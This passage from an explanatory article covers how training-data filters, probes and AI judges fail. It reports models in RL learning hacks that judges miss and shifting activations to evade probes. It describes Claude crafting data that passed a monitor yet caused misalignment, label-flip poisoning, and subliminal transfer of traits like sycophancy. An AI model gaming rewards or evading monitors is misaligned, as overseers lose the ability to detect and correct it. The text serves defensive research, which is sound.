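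A filter for training data would have the same weakness if its scores clustered at 20 and 30. Moving the cut-off to 25 wouldn't help, because the decision would still depend on which of the two scores the judge gave. The developer could plot the scores before choosing a cut-off, and send the answers in the two clusters to a person or a different classifier. A proportional penalty would be less fragile, because it would change by only a tenth of its range between 20 and 30.

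### When the source of the data adapts

So far we have assumed that the classifier's error rates stay fixed once the threshold is set. But a model in training changes its responses, and a person or program that supplies data can revise rejected samples. The classifier's accuracy on old data is then a poor guide to how well it will work on new data.

Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial monitors, which they made by randomly flipping true labels until the monitors were right 90% or 70% of the time. These monitors did at least as well in training as the real probe and judge, whose accuracy on programming answers before training was 76% and 86%. Random mistakes have no pattern that a model could learn to use, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack every time. The model learned to write more of the hacks that the judge missed, and other judges missed them too. In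 three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Replacing the judge, or adding another with similar weaknesses, would therefore have restored only part of the protection.

Fixed penalties based on the probe also gradually shifted the model's internal activations, so that the same kinds of response got lower scores. In one run where hacking never took hold, the probe falsely flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by the end. A drop in flags can therefore mean that a model has become harder to monitor rather than better behaved.

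Screening with the probe produced no such shift. A dropped response has no advantage, so the update never directly rewards the model for lowering the probe's score. Some runs still ended in hacking because the model used hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening with a judge worked no better than penalties.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked a Claude model to produce training data that would get past a monitor resembling the company's own and still cause misalignment in a small research model. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided, the monitor is one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. The result doesn't show how often such data would get through in practice, but it does show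 that data can pass a screen and still be unsafe to train on.

Hiding the score makes this kind of search harder. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can reveal up to 3.5 bits of information per attempt, while an accept-or-reject verdict reveals at most one bit. If a monitor rejects 90% of attempts, each verdict reveals only about 0.47 bits on average. A score also shows whether a small revision brought a sample closer to passing, even when the verdict stays the same.

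But the source doesn't need any feedback to benefit from a boundary in the wrong place. If each harmful sample independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples passes is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which reaches 90% with 22 samples. If the chance of passing is 1%, it takes about 230. Hiding both the score and the verdict wouldn't change these numbers, because they depend only on how many harmful samples the classifier mistakes for good ones. Making the boundary stricter would lower the chance of passing but discard more good data. Making it more accurate requires new evidence about which accepted samples are harmful.

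Collecting that evidence through random checks takes a lot of work. In the earlier example, 10 bad samples remain among the 9,415 that passed, and a developer would have to check about 2,400 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Checking samples just below the threshold first may be more efficient, so the developer should keep the scores even if the source sees only verdicts, or nothing at all. But this works only if the missed samples score at least slightly higher than ordinary text, and data written to get past the classifier may score no higher. Some harmful influences, such as traits that a judge passes on through its preferences, may not be visible in any single sample.

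## Can a biased judge steer a model through one bit at a time?

A judge can have preferences unrelated to the quality of an answer, and its developers may not know about them. If the judge writes training text, those preferences can affect every word. If it only reports which of two answers is better, each verdict carries at most one bit, and developers might hope that this is too little information to also convey those preferences.

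Each verdict carries at most one bit, but 10,000 verdicts can carry 10,000, and picking one favourite animal out of a thousand takes only about ten. A small, consistent bias is enough to steer the model, even if the judge isn't encoding a message. Suppose the judge's estimates of the quality gap between two answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.05 to the score of any answer with some irrelevant feature. When only one of the two answers has the feature, that answer wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could notice this in a single comparison, but over 10,000 such comparisons, answers with the feature win about 5,200 times, when chance would give 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50.

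The tilt is therefore four standard errors from zero. It would be five with the full scores, so reducing each score gap to one bit keeps 64% of the information about the bias. A well-placed threshold keeps the same share of the information about any average. Independent errors cancel over many comparisons, but the judge's bias accumulates because it recurs in the same direction.

### Subliminal learning

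In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of arbitrary numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then began to name owls as its favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the owl preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

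*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The teacher's instruction makes some number lists slightly more likely than others. The paper proves that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no other instruction would fit the lists as well. A student trained without the instruction can therefore fit the lists better by behaving as if it had received it.

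The effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it can occur without low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

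Coarsening a teacher model's output can keep a student model from learning a complicated trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on its answers to unrelated prompts. When a student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs. That fell to zero for a student trained only on the tokens the teacher wrote, although it did learn the correct answer format. But written text was enough to improve letter counting. Training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

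### Preference labels on random numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge's choices alone could transfer a preference. A student model without any instruction about animals wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, served as the judge and scored each list *c* by

$$\Delta s = \log p(c \mid \text{told to love cats}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

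The researchers used the highest-scoring list as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring list as the rejected one. They trained the student on these pairs with DPO, or fine-tuned it on the preferred lists alone. They also trained students with the labels reversed, and a control student on the choices of a judge with no favourite animal.

The table shows the change in the student's preference for the target animal relative to the control, apparently in percentage points, based on multiple-choice questions with five animals.

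| Animal | DPO | DPO, labels reversed | Fine-tuning on preferred lists | Fine-tuning on rejected lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | +1.98 | −0.28 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | +1.04 | −0.31 |

Every shift is in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the labels carried the preference, although the effect with DPO was tiny for pandas. In a second round, the gap between normal and reversed training grew for all three animals with fine-tuning but shrank for all three with DPO. The claim in the paper's abstract that the effect strengthens with repeated rounds of training therefore held for fine-tuning but not for DPO.

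The paper's conclusion describes the labels as a channel operating at "a single bit per sample", but this judge's choices could carry more. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to choose a best and a worst list out of five, so each choice can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Other common kinds of supervision can carry more:

| What the judge reports for one prompt | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| The better of two answers | 1 bit |
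| The best of five | 2.3 bits |
| The best and the worst of five | 4.3 bits |
| Pass or fail for each of eight | 8 bits |
| A full ranking of eight | 15.3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 for each of eight | 27.7 bits |

The judge was also unusual because subtracting the neutral score left almost nothing but a preference for cats to influence its choices. An ordinary judge's preferences would compete with its assessment of the answers.

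Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge, which saw two lists and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They compared students trained on normal labels with students trained on reversed labels, and counted how often the normally trained student favoured the target animal more. With the original judge and DPO, it did so on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. With the more realistic judge, it did so on 0%, 12% and 34%.

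If the labels had no effect, the figures should average about 50% over many training runs. Results as low as 0% and 12% therefore suggest either a shift in the wrong direction or chance differences between two students that affect every question alike. The paper's error margins reflect only the number of questions, so they don't show which explanation is right. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but not for cats (2%).

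### Scores in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a judge that scores responses during GRPO. For each prompt, a student model with one to two billion parameters wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that Kim and Choi had prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to it.

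Students also change for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, such as learning the required format. To separate these effects, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. One judge in each pair loved elephants, for example, and the other loved tigers. If *B* is the logarithm of how much more probable "elephant" is than "tiger" in a student's answers, the transfer is

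$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

They repeated this for two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 combinations. Two combinations failed because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, they established transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 may be a false alarm.

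The effects were small. A typical transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by a factor of 1.07 between the paired students, and the largest established transfer corresponds to a factor of 1.18. When Kim and Choi sampled full answers in 12 combinations, the students' choices shifted in two, by less than one percentage point, and neither shift remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

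A removal test showed that the judges' different preferences caused the transfer. Both judges scored every list, and each student received the reward

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

where *c* is the average of the two scores and *s* is half the difference between the student's own judge and the other one. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the original reward. With $\alpha = 0$, both students learn from the same average. In the two combinations tested, removing the difference lowered transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to about 0.005, neither distinguishable from zero. The students still changed as much overall.

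Kim and Choi then replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5, which kept their order but discarded the distances between them. Transfer fell from 0.073 to 0.060 in one combination and rose from 0.089 to 0.095 in the other, and neither change was significant. All 16 pairs of students moved in the judge's direction, so ranking didn't stop the transfer, though eight pairs per combination are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

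The 52% example helps explain why. A weak preference changes the order only when two lists would otherwise have nearly equal scores. These near-ties are uncommon, but whenever the order changes, the favoured list moves up a full rank, however weak the preference. The average ranks over many groups therefore still reflect the preference. However, a ranking of eight can carry 15.3 bits, and the experiments didn't include a pass-or-fail reward.

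The same method also transferred some less benign traits. In 12 further combinations, one judge loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge loved the opposite or a neutral manner. Six combinations showed transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

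### Does a different model family help?

When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other model family, none of the 46 combinations met their standard for transfer. They also detected no transfer in 16 tests with larger judges of eight billion parameters, some of them from the student's own family. These judges still scored some lists higher because of their favourite animal, but the lists they favoured differed from those the student's own base model favoured. The correlation between the two sets of preferences was at most 0.12, so the updates had little tendency to move the student towards the animal.

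This protection may not extend to ordinary text, where a preference can depend on meaning and tone that every model recognises. Hu and colleagues had a small OLMo model score 740,000 existing preference pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic, or to be evil, increased its preference for the chosen answer. They kept the top 25,000 pairs for each instruction and used them to train the small model and four unrelated ones. The trained models showed more of the intended trait than models trained on randomly selected pairs. Hu and colleagues didn't change any labels, but choosing 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 can carry about six bits of information per selected pair.

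Preference data can also push a model consistently in one direction without a biased judge. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the training of OLMo-3-7B. For about half of its preference data, the developers labelled every answer from Qwen3-32B as better than the answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller model to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After DPO on the full dataset, the rate at which OLMo abandoned correct answers when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%.

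The labels determined the direction of the effect. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, while reversing those labels gave 0.6%. Yet only 11 examples in the dataset, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect, which suggests the tilt was spread over much of the data.

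### When someone flips the labels

Someone with access to the labels can also corrupt them deliberately. Research on random mistakes came up with a correction that developers can apply if they know the error rate $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for DPO as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{given label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

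On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. The division magnifies the remaining noise, so training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. That is about 3 times as many if 20% of the labels are wrong, 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

Deliberate flips have no comparable safe percentage, because an attacker can concentrate them on one topic. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comparisons concern a dangerous topic. Flipping 150 of those corrupts 0.15% of the dataset but reverses three-quarters of the comparisons on that topic. Since 2023, several groups have developed attacks that plant or flip comparisons to push a model towards a chosen behaviour.

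Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much each flip can do. They assume a simple policy whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. If $v$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, flipping their label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by

$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g = \beta v$$

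whatever the policy has learned so far. The features have a length of at most 1, so $v$ has a length of at most 2, and flipping *K* of *N* labels shifts the average gradient by at most $2\beta K/N$. An attacker who could submit arbitrary scores would face no such limit. One-bit labels therefore do protect against a single enormous lie, but an attacker with many labels can still do a lot of damage.

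The formula also shows in advance which labels would do the most damage if flipped. As a defence, Yang and colleagues propose discarding the *K* pairs with the most different features, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. They tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the greatest effect, discarding them reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the best case for the defence, since it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had changed.

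The defence did much less against flips chosen to push the policy towards a particular target. It lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when both policies also had a penalty for moving away from their starting point. With fewer flips, discarding good data could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues call a 30% flip rate a severe stress test. The main experiments trained a simple policy on fixed text features instead of training a full language model.

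Developers can also try to find the flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong as training proceeds. After random flips to 20% of the labels, the average estimate was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the others. A flipped pair got a higher estimate than an unflipped one 73% of the time. That is reliable enough to help reduce the weight of doubtful labels, but not to identify an attacker. Before any tampering, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a held-out set, so deliberate flips can be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

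### Reducing precision or influence

Ranks and one-bit verdicts mainly make a judge less precise. They limit the damage from any one verdict, but in the earlier example a steady bias loses only about a third of its information, and collecting more verdicts makes up for the loss. Randomly flipping some verdicts wouldn't help either, because it would weaken the honest judgements as much as the bias.

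As with the reward levels discussed earlier, coarsening can remove a small bias if the judge can rate two good answers as equal. If the judge had to pick a winner, that bias would decide. A pass-or-fail verdict on each answer can therefore leave less room for bias than a forced choice between the two, even though the two verdicts together can carry more bits. In the experiments with number lists, the judge had no way to rate lists as equal. No list was better than another, so even a trivial preference could affect the order.

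A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the student closer to its starting point, isn't a reliable defence. When Feng and colleagues trained students on preference pairs selected for a love of owls, raising DPO's penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer. At 0.02, the students barely acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so a typical training run may produce a weaker effect.

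To reduce a biased judge's influence, developers have to let it decide less. On questions with an answer key, they can use the key instead of the judge, which removes its influence completely. On other questions, they can take a majority vote among judges with unrelated biases. Suppose one of three judges favours some feature 52% of the time, and the other two are unbiased and disagree on half the pairs. The biased judge then decides only that half, and the majority favours the feature 51% of the time. If the other two disagree on only 18% of pairs, that figure falls to about 50.4%. A median gives the same protection against one strategic report. Three copies of one model would share the same bias, so a vote among them would not reduce it.

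Developers can also draw answers from many models and choose the pairs at random, instead of letting the judge pick the best and worst answers from a large pool. Blank and colleagues report that training on the pairs in OLMo's data whose answers came from a pool of 23 models increased sycophantic agreement less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

Some biases can be found before training. Kim and Choi propose giving the judge a named disposition and then its opposite, and checking whether the difference between the two sets of scores would move the student towards that disposition. In their 12 tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this check correctly predicted the three cases where the disposition did not transfer and the initial direction of change in the other nine. The check can only find dispositions that someone thinks to test.

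Hu and colleagues instead search for a written instruction that would explain the training data. In 18 of 20 searches on number lists, the instruction named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also recovered descriptions of sycophancy or malice from most of the selected preference data, though they tested it only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait. This search can work with one-bit labels, but Kim and Choi's check requires the judge's full scores, so developers should keep those scores even if they train only on the one-bit labels.
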